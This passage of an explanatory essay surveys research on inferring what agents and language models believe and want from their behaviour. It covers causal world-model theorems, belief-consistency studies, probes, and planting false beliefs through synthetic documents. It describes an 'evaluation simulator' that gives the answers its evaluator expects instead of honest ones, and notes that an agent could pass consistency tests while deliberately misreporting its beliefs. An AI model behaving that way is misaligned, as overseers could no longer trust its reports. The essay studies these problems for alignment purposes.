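| Agent | Red item in training | Harmless item that it sees us paint red | Red item when it has a shield against harm |
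|---|---|---|---|
| Red-avoider | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Dye-blamer | Leaves it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Sign-reader | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |

The shield shows whether the agent is trying to avoid harm or the colour red, and the paint shows what it believes about the dye. Taking the item is better evidence than leaving it, because an agent that wants to avoid harm but doesn't understand shields would also leave the red items, and we would wrongly conclude that it was avoiding the colour.

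### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

A distribution shift is a change between the conditions an AI system was trained in and those it now faces. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that chooses well after a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model lists the variables in an environment, such as colour and harm, and specifies which influence which, and how strongly. We can work out the agent's causal model from its choices alone.

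The theorem has four main assumptions:

1. We know the agent's goal, as an exact score for every outcome.
2. The agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that its score depends on. Leaving an item does not make it harmless, for example.
3. The best decision depends on what the environment is like, so no single choice is always best.
4. The agent knows what has changed, and chooses well after every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without taking account of the others, such as painting every item red or swapping red and blue.

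The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. The hunger test did this by making the meal more valuable, but here we vary the odds. Suppose we show the agent a red item and explain how we prepared it. With probability *q* we picked an item at random and painted it red. Otherwise we painted an item red and then made sure that it was harmless. Let *p* be the probability that a random item is harmful once we have painted it red. The item in front of the agent is then harmful with probability *qp*, so the expected score for taking it is

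(1 − *qp*) × 1 + *qp* × (−9) = 1 − 10*qp*

Leaving the item scores 0, so the agent should switch from taking it to leaving it when *q* reaches 1/(10*p*). The sign-reader thinks paint makes no difference, so its *p* is 1/2 and it switches at *q* = 0.2. The dye-blamer's *p* is 1, so it switches at 0.1. The red-avoider never takes the item, even when *q* is 0 and the item is certainly harmless.

We can then do the same with blue paint. If an item painted blue is as likely to be harmful as one painted red, colour doesn't cause harm. Richens and Everitt compare interventions in this way to recover every variable that affects the score, including those the agent can't observe.

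The model we recover is the true one, because the theorem covers only agents that choose well. If the dye is harmless, the dye-blamer loses points whenever *q* is between 0.1 and 0.2, so it doesn't satisfy the fourth assumption. The theorem does allow an agent's expected score to be slightly below the best possible, but the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and we may miss some weak causal links. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in environments where the numbers cancel out exactly.

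Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients by making random decisions. To choose well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well would need to have learned the same things.

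This is a strong result, but its condition is demanding, since the agent must cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable. An agent that we have watched only in training has not shown that it can do this, and its training may not contain the information it would need. Records in which red and harm always go together are the same whether the dye causes the harm or a toxin causes both. An agent that learned only from such records would need luck or some further assumption to choose correctly after we painted the items.

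### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Their agent takes instructions, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Their only assumption about its skill is that it succeeds reasonably often compared with the best possible agent. They also assume that the environment has a finite number of states and unchanging rules, and that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

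Suppose we want to find the probability *P* that opening a crate produces a red item. We offer the agent a choice of two goals, to be achieved by opening crates 100 times:

- get a red item at most *r* times
- get a red item more than *r* times

The second goal is easier when *r* is small, but the first becomes easier as *r* grows, so a good agent switches to the first when *r* reaches the typical number of red items. If it switches at about 30, *P* is about 0.3. Repeating this for every action and result gives a model that could simulate the whole environment.

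How accurate the model must be depends on two numbers. One is *n*, the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can manage. The other is *δ*, the largest fraction of the best possible chance of success that it gives up. The error in our estimate of *P* is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.3 and goals of 101 steps, this is about 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.09 if it succeeds half as often as it could. With goals of 10,001 steps, the error is below 0.01 even for the less successful agent. So an agent that often fails must still have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough. It could still be ignorant of very rare events, because an error of 0.01 is large compared with a probability of 0.001.

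The result does not hold for agents that care only about what happens next. If one lever produces food more often than another, an agent that wants food on its next move needs to know only which lever is better. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. Refusing a caterpillar is also a one-step choice, which helps explain why we could infer so little from it.

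They also tried the method on agents in a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. This matters because real agents are usually good at some tasks and hopeless at others.

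Richens and colleagues show that the information in the recovered model is present in the agent's choices. They don't show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Whether the agent believes what is in the model depends on what a belief is. If a belief is a pattern of action, these limits hardly matter, because we have found the pattern. If a belief is an inner representation, we have good evidence that the information is somewhere inside the agent, but we don't know what form it takes.

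The method also recovers how the environment really works, so as it stands it can't reveal a false belief. To find the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's choices would nearly always be good if that model were true, rather than that the agent actually succeeds. On this assumption, an agent that switched at 60 would believe that crates produce red items 60 per cent of the time, even if the real figure was 30. But we can't observe whether an agent's choices are good according to its own model, although we can observe whether it succeeds.

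An agent needs to know less to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment than to cope with changes to that environment. As long as nobody in the store paints anything, the dye-blamer and the sign-reader could carry out every instruction equally well, because their disagreement about the dye would never affect what they did.

### Predicting an agent's choices in new conditions

We often have only an agent's past behaviour from which to predict what it will do somewhere new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much we can predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its world model implies is best for a known goal, and that it correctly predicts what each decision leads to in training. We don't know what else it believes.

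Suppose we know that the agent in the store wants to avoid harm, but not whether it thinks the dye causes the harm. We tell it that we have painted all the items red, then offer it one at random. Half of them were red already, and it knows that these are harmful. Even if it thinks the others are still harmless, taking an item has an expected score of −4, so it will leave the item whatever it believes about the dye.

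But suppose we paint all the items blue. The dye-blamer thinks they are all harmless and takes one, while the sign-reader thinks half are harmful and takes none. We could not tell from any record of training which will happen.

Bellot and colleagues use a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B. In training A helps 60 per cent of patients and B helps 40 per cent. The AI then moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The table gives the results that two world models predict, both of which fit everything that happened in training:

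| Treatment | Patients helped in training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 80% |

An AI with the first model would choose A for the new patients, and one with the second would choose B. The possible models can differ only within limits. In training, 40 per cent of patients had that blood pressure without the drug. A helped all of them and B helped half, which puts A ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. Nobody has seen what either treatment does to the other 60 per cent at that blood pressure, so those patients could add up to 60 points to A's lead or take up to 60 away. The AI may therefore believe that A is anywhere from 40 points worse than B to 80 points better.

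If that blood pressure had occurred naturally in 90 per cent of patients, and they had responded in the same way, A would have been 45 points ahead with only 10 points in doubt, and we could have ruled out B. So we can predict an agent's choices better when the new conditions were already common in training. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if the agent learns only that blood pressure now works differently, but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't rule out any choice.

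The same paper shows that some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in familiar conditions. One example is whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group. On one common definition, this is what it means for the AI to regard its decision as fair. The AI's behaviour is always compatible both with believing the decision was fair and with believing it was very unfair.

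All this assumes that the AI's goal is to help patients by the measure we use. If it has learned to pursue a different measure, and we know nothing about how the two are related, we can't predict anything. But if a patient who does well by our measure has at least a 90 per cent chance of doing well by the AI's, the range of possible beliefs widens only a little. It now runs from B being 64 points better to A being 82 points better.

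### When we don't know how well the agent reasons

The store example assumed that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward, which is what it wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including mistakes and false beliefs. They prove that any reward fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner.

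Here are four explanations of why the agent leaves red items:

- It wants to avoid harm, and plans well.
- It wants to come to harm, and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- It wants nothing, and leaves red items out of a fixed habit.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, for its own sake.

Further tests will not eliminate the last three, since we can extend each of them to fit whatever the agent does next. For example, if the agent takes red items when it has a shield, we could say that it wanted harm and made another mistake.

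Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Together these determine the agent's behaviour, so the program can't be much shorter than one that produces the behaviour directly. The fixed habit adds only an empty reward to the behaviour, so it's about as simple as an explanation can be. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns any sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program.

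They also argue that a sensible explanation of a human being would be much longer than the silly ones, because it would have to describe all our biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such details. This argument about length is a conjecture, and it is less persuasive for a simple program with few biases, although the minus sign is a problem for any agent.

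People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that we did not learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Many earlier methods for inferring goals assumed that people choose at random but pick better options more often. These methods go wrong when somebody keeps making the same mistake.

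The theorems about world models partly replace the assumption that an agent is rational with the assumption that it succeeds. Richens and colleagues require only that the agent often achieves the goals we set it. This is a better starting point because we can count successes without knowing how the agent reasons. The requirement also excludes an agent that always does the opposite of what would achieve its goal. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses the best option according to its own model, but they show how to weaken this assumption to allow for an agent that overlooks small differences between its options.

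### Agents that answer questions

We can ask an agent what it believes if it can answer questions, but its answers can replace these tests only if they are honest. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training an AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about things its developers can't check. "Latent" means hidden from the developers.

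*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Developers can reward correct answers about temperature because they have the measurements. The reports don't include sunshine, so developers can't directly reward correct answers about it, even though the AI may be able to infer from the measurements whether the sun was shining, perhaps better than the developers can.

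An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will occasionally make an honest decision that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues use the theorem of Richens and Everitt to show that the difference between truthful and honest answers disappears for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, since its best guesses are then always true. This suggests a simple plan of rewarding true answers in the hope of getting an honest agent.

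The plan can fail because of what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviours are best for both in every training condition. The store is ambiguous between avoiding harm and avoiding red. An agent could get a perfect score after learning either goal, but once we handed out shields, an agent that had learned to avoid red would leave safe items behind. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

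For the weather reporter, the two goals are to give the true answer and to give the answer that the evaluator (whoever or whatever marks the answers) will think is true. Suppose the developers judge from the temperature whether it was sunny, and are right on every day in training. Now suppose a later day is warm but overcast. Both an honest agent and an agent that aims to match the evaluator infer from the rainfall and wind that it was overcast. The honest agent reports this, while the other answers that it was sunny. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an evaluation simulator.

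Theorem 5.2 in their paper makes this general. It assumes that:

1. the evaluator rewards the answers it thinks most likely to be true;
2. it makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other conditions;
3. the training method is indifferent between agents that do perfectly in training, so that for all the developers know it could produce any of them.

If the evaluator is always right in training but can be wrong elsewhere, the training method may produce not an honest agent but an evaluation simulator, which matches the evaluator in all conditions. The simulator's answers in training are as accurate as possible, so nothing in training rules it out. But in any condition where the evaluator is wrong, the simulator will give the wrong answer too.

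The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that gets perfect marks from the evaluator must then repeat those mistakes, so none of these agents is honest.

The theorem shows only that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, not that training will produce a dishonest one or is even likely to. The result depends mostly on the third assumption, and a real training method might favour honest agents, for instance because honesty is easier to learn than predicting an evaluator. But developers who rely on this need evidence for it, which they can't get from the agent's behaviour in training.

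### Why the results don't conflict

It may seem odd that we can recover an agent's whole model of the world from its choices, and yet can't be sure of training it to report whether the sun was shining. The results are compatible because they assume different things about the agent's goal and about the conditions in which we can observe it:

| The agent's goal | What we observe | What we can infer |
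|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | Good choices after every local change to the environment | The causal model of everything that affects its score |
| Whatever we ask for | Success at long tasks in one environment | How likely each result of each action is |
| Known exactly | Choices and results in training only | Limits on what it will choose elsewhere |
| Unknown | Perfect answers in training only | Not whether it will be honest elsewhere |
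| Unknown, and so is how well it reasons | Any behaviour at all | Nothing about its goal |

Knowing the agent's goal matters because a single choice depends on both belief and value, as it did for the chicken. The agent that switches at *q* = 0.2 could be a sign-reader that counts harm as a loss of 9 points, or a dye-blamer that counts it as a loss of 4.

In the proof of Friedl and colleagues, the evaluation simulator pursues the wrong goal but has an entirely accurate world model. If we somehow knew that its goal was to match the evaluator, we could in principle use the method of Richens and Everitt to recover what it believes about sunshine, since sunshine affects the measurements and the measurements affect the evaluator. Its answers mislead us only if we take them for honest reports.

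More tests would help if we could choose the right ones. We can in the store, because we know which items are harmful whatever colour we paint them. To catch an evaluation simulator, we need a question that the evaluator gets wrong and we can answer correctly. We could create such questions by withholding information from the evaluator. They would expose an agent that had learned to match that evaluator, but not one that had learned to match our own beliefs. We wouldn't notice that second agent's mistakes on questions where we are wrong ourselves.

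Developers could instead look for evidence inside the agent, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such evidence as feedback in training. Their theorem does not rule this out, because the training method would no longer depend on behaviour alone. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

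## Language models asked the same question in many forms

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, then adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. When asked what it believes, the model might produce a plausible reply that is unconnected with anything else it would write or do. One check is to ask the question in a different form and see whether the answers agree. Someone who really thinks it will rain will also advise you to take an umbrella, and won't bet on a dry afternoon.

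This check is much cleaner with a language model than with a chicken, which remembers eating one test caterpillar when we offer it the next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) notes that a language model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. We can give it the same facts in sixteen separate conversations, with a different question each time, and no answer will affect the others.

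### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models and three kinds of problem:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a few facts about a real patient from an American health survey, such as age, weight and whether they have diabetes. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to work out which. The model reads what one of the other players has seen and heard so far. The unknown is whether a certain player is a werewolf.
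- **Social science.** The model reads about two versions of a survey experiment. The unknown is whether the first version produced a higher average result than the second.

There were 500 cases of each kind, and 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely the unknown was: as a number, as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was open, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came with a rule, in one of three forms:

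| Form of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

Under each of these three rules, anyone who goes by expected value should say yes when the probability is above 1/5. Smolin and Wilder used four such thresholds, from 5 to 33 per cent. Ramsey's method of measuring belief also relied on choices between gambles, but a language model can read the terms of a gamble and a chicken can't.

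Smolin and Wilder then supposed that the model has a single degree of belief about each case, *z*, which nobody can observe directly. If *P* is the chance that the model says yes to a certain question, then

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*z*/(1 − *z*))

The formula relates the odds of a yes to the odds the model gives to the unknown. The number *b* measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and it must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together, *a* and *b* determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no.

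Suppose this point is 0.2 and *b* is 2. The model will then say yes 80 per cent of the time when its degree of belief is 1/3, and 20 per cent of the time when it is 1/9. If *b* is only 0.5, these figures become 59 and 41 per cent, so the belief makes little difference to the model's answer.

Each question has its own *a* and *b*, which Smolin and Wilder estimated from some of the cases and then kept fixed. In the remaining cases only *z* could vary, so one number had to account for all sixteen answers about a patient. If a model's answers depended mainly on the wording of the question, no single value of *z* would predict them.

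### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 on all three kinds of problem, and the less capable ones scored much lower. Neither allowing each case a second hidden number nor using a more flexible formula improved the predictions.

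These predictions relied on the model's answers to the same kinds of question about other cases. A harder test is to predict a kind of decision we have never seen it make. Smolin and Wilder used one general rule, that the chance of a yes depends on how far *z* is above the level stated in the question. They fitted the rule to two of the three forms and predicted the third, then fitted it to two subjects and predicted the third, and finally did both at once. For example, they might predict bets about werewolves from non-betting decisions about patients and experiments.

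The predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate even when both the form of the question and its subject were new. This is the study's most impressive result, because a formula that only fit quirks of wording would have failed on new wording. Predictions for weaker models became much worse under the same conditions.

Many of the weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes under an equivalent rule about costs, as a person who dislikes gambling might, so their answers were not simply random. If a model turns down all bets a little too readily, its choices still depend on its belief, although someone who saw it state a probability of 40 per cent and then turn down a bet at 2 to 1 might conclude that it had no settled belief. The difference between bets and other rules had largely disappeared in the strongest models, which also came closest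 to switching at the stated level.

For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability gave Smolin and Wilder more than 90 per cent of the predictive success they got from using all the other answers, so we hardly need all sixteen questions for these models.

The method can also reveal false beliefs, which the theorems about trained agents cannot do as they stand. A model convinced that tall people get kidney disease could give sixteen consistent answers about every tall patient. We would infer a high *z*, and a blood test would show the belief was false.

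### The model or the conversation

So far we have spoken of what "the model" believes, but the believer could instead be the model in one particular conversation. Many people can talk to the same model at once, and two conversations that begin with the same facts can go different ways, because current models write out their reasoning before they answer and chance affects what they write.

To test this, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases of each kind without giving a number. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times. Smolin and Wilder then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time.

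About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between pieces of reasoning, and half from differences between answers that followed the same piece. If belief belonged only to the model, it should not matter which reasoning came before an answer. Answers from one conversation helped to predict decisions in another about the same case, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decisions usually predicted them better, sometimes by a lot.

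The model therefore seems to have a rough opinion at the start of every conversation, which the conversation can make more definite. The same is true of a person who thinks a question through on two different days. But neither of these models is among the strongest in the study, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

### Whether the stated belief is the one acted on

A doctor might tell a patient that the risk of heart disease is 30 per cent while privately acting on a hunch that it is 60. In an earlier study with Wilder, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, proposed two conditions that a stated belief must meet if it is the one that the agent acts on:

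1. **It sums up what the agent knows.** Take all the patients to whom a model gives a 30 per cent probability of heart disease. If those it diagnoses as ill really are ill more often than the others, its decisions contain information that its stated belief leaves out.
2. **It guides action.** As the stated probability of illness rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

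Neither condition requires us to know what the agent values. We needed to know how much the chicken minded being poisoned because we were trying to work out its degree of belief. Here we already have a number and only want to know whether the choices fit it. The second condition is met if some set of values would make all the shifts go in the right direction.

Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the agent behaves exactly as some roughly rational agent would if it really held the stated beliefs. We need both conditions. An agent that stated random numbers and made random choices would meet the first, because its choices would contain no information for the stated beliefs to leave out.

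The study tested four models on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or decline to decide. They gave their probabilities and their decisions in separate conversations.

| Model | First condition | Average gain in predicting illness from also knowing the decision | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | Failed on all 4 problems | 5% | Clearly met on 2, weakly on 2 |
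| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Failed on all 4 | 6% | Clearly met on 2, weakly on 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Failed on all 4 | 5% | Clearly met on 3, weakly on 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Failed on all 4 | 15% | Clearly met on 2, weakly on 1, failed on 1 |

"Weakly" means that the choices did not shift the wrong way, but that Yamin and colleagues could not show that the choices always shifted the right way.

Every model's decisions reflected some information that its stated beliefs left out, though usually not much. This could happen without the models hiding anything, because a model's estimate may vary from one conversation to the next. Any single statement of the estimate would then be slightly off, and a decision made in another conversation would provide some of the missing information. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by inferring the belief from many answers. When they checked the first condition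 for the inferred belief, the most capable models came close to meeting it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. If half the patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 30 per cent risk and non-smokers 10 per cent, it should give a 20 per cent risk to a patient whose smoking status is unknown. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, including some that did well on the tests involving decisions. A model may therefore act on degrees of belief that don't obey the laws of probability, like the cautious chicken whose degrees of belief did not add up to 1.

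### When statements and actions come apart

An earlier study had given a much bleaker picture. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three situations:

- They asked how likely some future event was, then showed the model the odds on a prediction market and gave it an imaginary $100 to bet. No model bet on the side that its stated belief favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.
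- They let the model look up the answer to a quiz question if it was unsure. Most models did this more often when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate.
- They told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to give up the answers they were less sure of, but they also abandoned some confident answers and stuck to some doubtful ones.

The most striking result is that some models' bets did worse than coin tosses would have. The market odds are also evidence, so a model might sensibly have revised its estimate after seeing them. But moving its estimate part of the way towards the market odds would be a reason to bet less, not to bet on the other side.

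A simpler mistake could explain some of the bets. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and the market gives it 80 per cent, the model should bet against the event, but it might bet on the event because that outcome is more likely. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, but that check would not have caught this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

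Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations and think both are probably true to some extent. Their methods for measuring confidence may not have captured the belief that the models acted on, or the models may have had no fixed confidence to capture.

The newer results suggest that the second explanation is less true of stronger models. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number could account for the answers of their best models, and that those models followed the terms of a bet much as they followed any other rule. But Smolin and Wilder did not repeat the tests with the search tool or the challenged answers, so stronger models might still fail those.

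Recent models can still act in ways that their stated beliefs don't explain. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models which way a market would move when its direction was provably unpredictable. Given only the question, they picked a direction 6.5 per cent of the time. As Aggarwal added more professional-looking but useless market data, this rose to 54 per cent, while the probabilities they stated barely changed. The effect varied widely between models. It was strong in three and slight in two, while four never picked a direction and three did so regardless of the data.

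*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. Models often gave useful estimates of how likely they were to be right, but still answered when the penalty for a wrong answer was so heavy that they should have declined.

The difference may arise because most of Smolin and Wilder's questions told the model how to turn its belief into a decision. A model that is good at following such instructions may be worse at deciding for itself when it knows enough to act. If so, the models failed because they didn't use their beliefs, not because they had none. Similarly, an employee may know that a forecast is worthless and still present it confidently to the board.

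### What counts as a belief

Whether a model that passes these tests has beliefs depends on what a belief is. The tests best suit interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour if we assume it is rational. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version of this view for language models in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). Their version, as Smolin and Wilder quote it, requires only that the predictions be good enough. The predictions are clearly good enough for the strongest models on these three kinds of problem.

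An obvious objection is that a very simple program could also pass. A program that added up a patient's risk factors and compared the total with whatever level we set would make perfectly consistent decisions, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. An interpretationist can reply that we can predict this program's decisions from the sum, without mentioning beliefs. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a language model will judge a patient, a liar and an experiment from ordinary written descriptions. This reply is reasonable, but it makes belief depend partly on how much we know about the mechanism.

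In "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to have most of the dispositions we associate with believing it, including dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want one, but will also be surprised to find none and will conclude that there is no need to go to the shop. The sixteen questions test only a few of these dispositions, and none that involve feeling. Schwitzgebel allows for cases between believing and not believing, and on this view a strong language model may well be one.

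In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Goldstein and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models have inner representations of the world. They thought that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have them. The new results provide some evidence that they do, because a disposition that carries over from patients to werewolves is fairly stable. Aggarwal's results are evidence against stable dispositions, at least in the models that a page of irrelevant figures could sway.

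Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubted that we could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. We can't pay a model for a good forecast, they argued, and it may not care about money anyway. Since we can inspect everything that happens inside it, they proposed looking there for a state that works like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

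- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about things that the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It gives consistent results for related sentences, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** It takes the same form whatever the subject, whether cities or numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Coherence is easy to overlook. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small program called a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence was true. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time. But their sentences contained no negations, and when Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth, much as redness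 correlated with harm in the store.

Smolin and Wilder's results resemble coherence and uniformity, but they concern the model's behaviour, not its internal states. The best evidence of use comes from changing a model's internal state and observing the effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult multiple-choice questions and allowed them to abstain. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they measured how internal activity differed between questions on which the model was confident and those on which it was not. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

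This shows that an inner state produced the behaviour, which we could not learn from sixteen answers. But that state may not be confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose their examples by comparing how strongly the model favoured its best answer with how strongly it favoured not answering, so the state they found may partly be an inclination to answer, which would have the same effect as confidence.

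### Why looking inside is not enough

The doubt about what Kumaran and colleagues changed is an example of a general problem. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that we can't tell what an inner state is without seeing how the system behaves in many circumstances. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that birds can fly.

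Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. This assumption can be accurate, fit with the barrister's other assumptions, and guide everything the barrister does in court, so it could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But acceptance depends on the practical situation, while belief depends on the evidence and stays the same when only the stakes change. To distinguish them, we have to change the stakes or the evidence and see what happens. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, as researchers now use them, can do this.

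The decision tasks do part of what Friedman and Duede ask for. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes from 2 to 1 up to 19 to 1. In the strongest models, the level at which they said yes changed with the stakes, but the inferred belief stayed the same, as a belief should. An assumption adopted for practical purposes might well have changed. The stakes were very mild, though, since they were only points in an imaginary bet.

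So neither kind of evidence can replace the other. To find a belief inside a model, we first need to know what the model would do if it had that belief, and for a few questions we can learn this quite precisely from the decision tasks. We then need to look inside the model to find out whether a single state produces all the answers or whether the model computes a similar estimate from scratch each time.

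### What the decision tasks don't test

Each of Smolin and Wilder's problems had one unknown with two possible answers and called for a single decision. Models now do many tasks unlike these. Friedman and Duede mention systems that write programs and send emails, and a model doing this must keep track of many things nobody has asked it about. We don't know whether one number per question would predict the model's actions over a long task, and Smolin and Wilder leave this for future work.

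The tasks also measure how strongly a model believes something without testing what it believes. The number behind its answers about kidney disease could be its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, or its estimate of whether a doctor would think so. These two would nearly always agree, as foul taste and poison do in the chicken's yard, and a model could base sixteen consistent answers on either. To separate them, we would need cases that doctors usually get wrong, and a model with enough information to get them right.

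For the same reason, consistency is not evidence of honesty. The weather reporter that always gave the answer its evaluator expected could be as consistent as an honest one. Yamin and colleagues say that a sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting what it believes. It would only need to choose actions that match its false reports.

We also learn little from the tasks about how a model's beliefs change. The cases differ in their evidence, but nobody gave a model a patient's profile, asked for its opinion, and then added a test result that should have changed it. A model's training is the nearest thing it has to the chicken's past, but nobody in these studies varied the training to see which beliefs it would produce, as psychologists varied rats' experience by making them ill after one drink and not another.

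## Language models given a false belief or a role to play

Researchers can control what a language model learns from by training it on documents they have invented. If thousands of these documents state the same falsehood and the model then acts as if it were true, we know where the model got the idea and that it is wrong, whereas we seldom know either about a wild bird's beliefs.

### A model that bakes cakes too hot

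Bakers usually set the oven to about 350°F (177°C) for a cake. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught a language model that the standard temperature is 450°F (232°C). They did it in three steps:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, complete with reasons and consequences.
2. They had another language model write and revise 40,000 documents from that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers.
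3. They trained the first model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

This method, synthetic document finetuning, costs about $80 per falsehood. Slocum and colleagues tried it with 24 falsehoods, usually one at a time in the model Llama 3.3 70B, and compared it with two other methods. One states the falsehood in a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's first message. The other edits the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to replace one answer with another.

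A model that had only learned to say "450" when someone asked for a temperature would pass a direct test. They therefore also gave the models tasks in which the temperature mattered but nobody mentioned it:

- write the code for a smart oven
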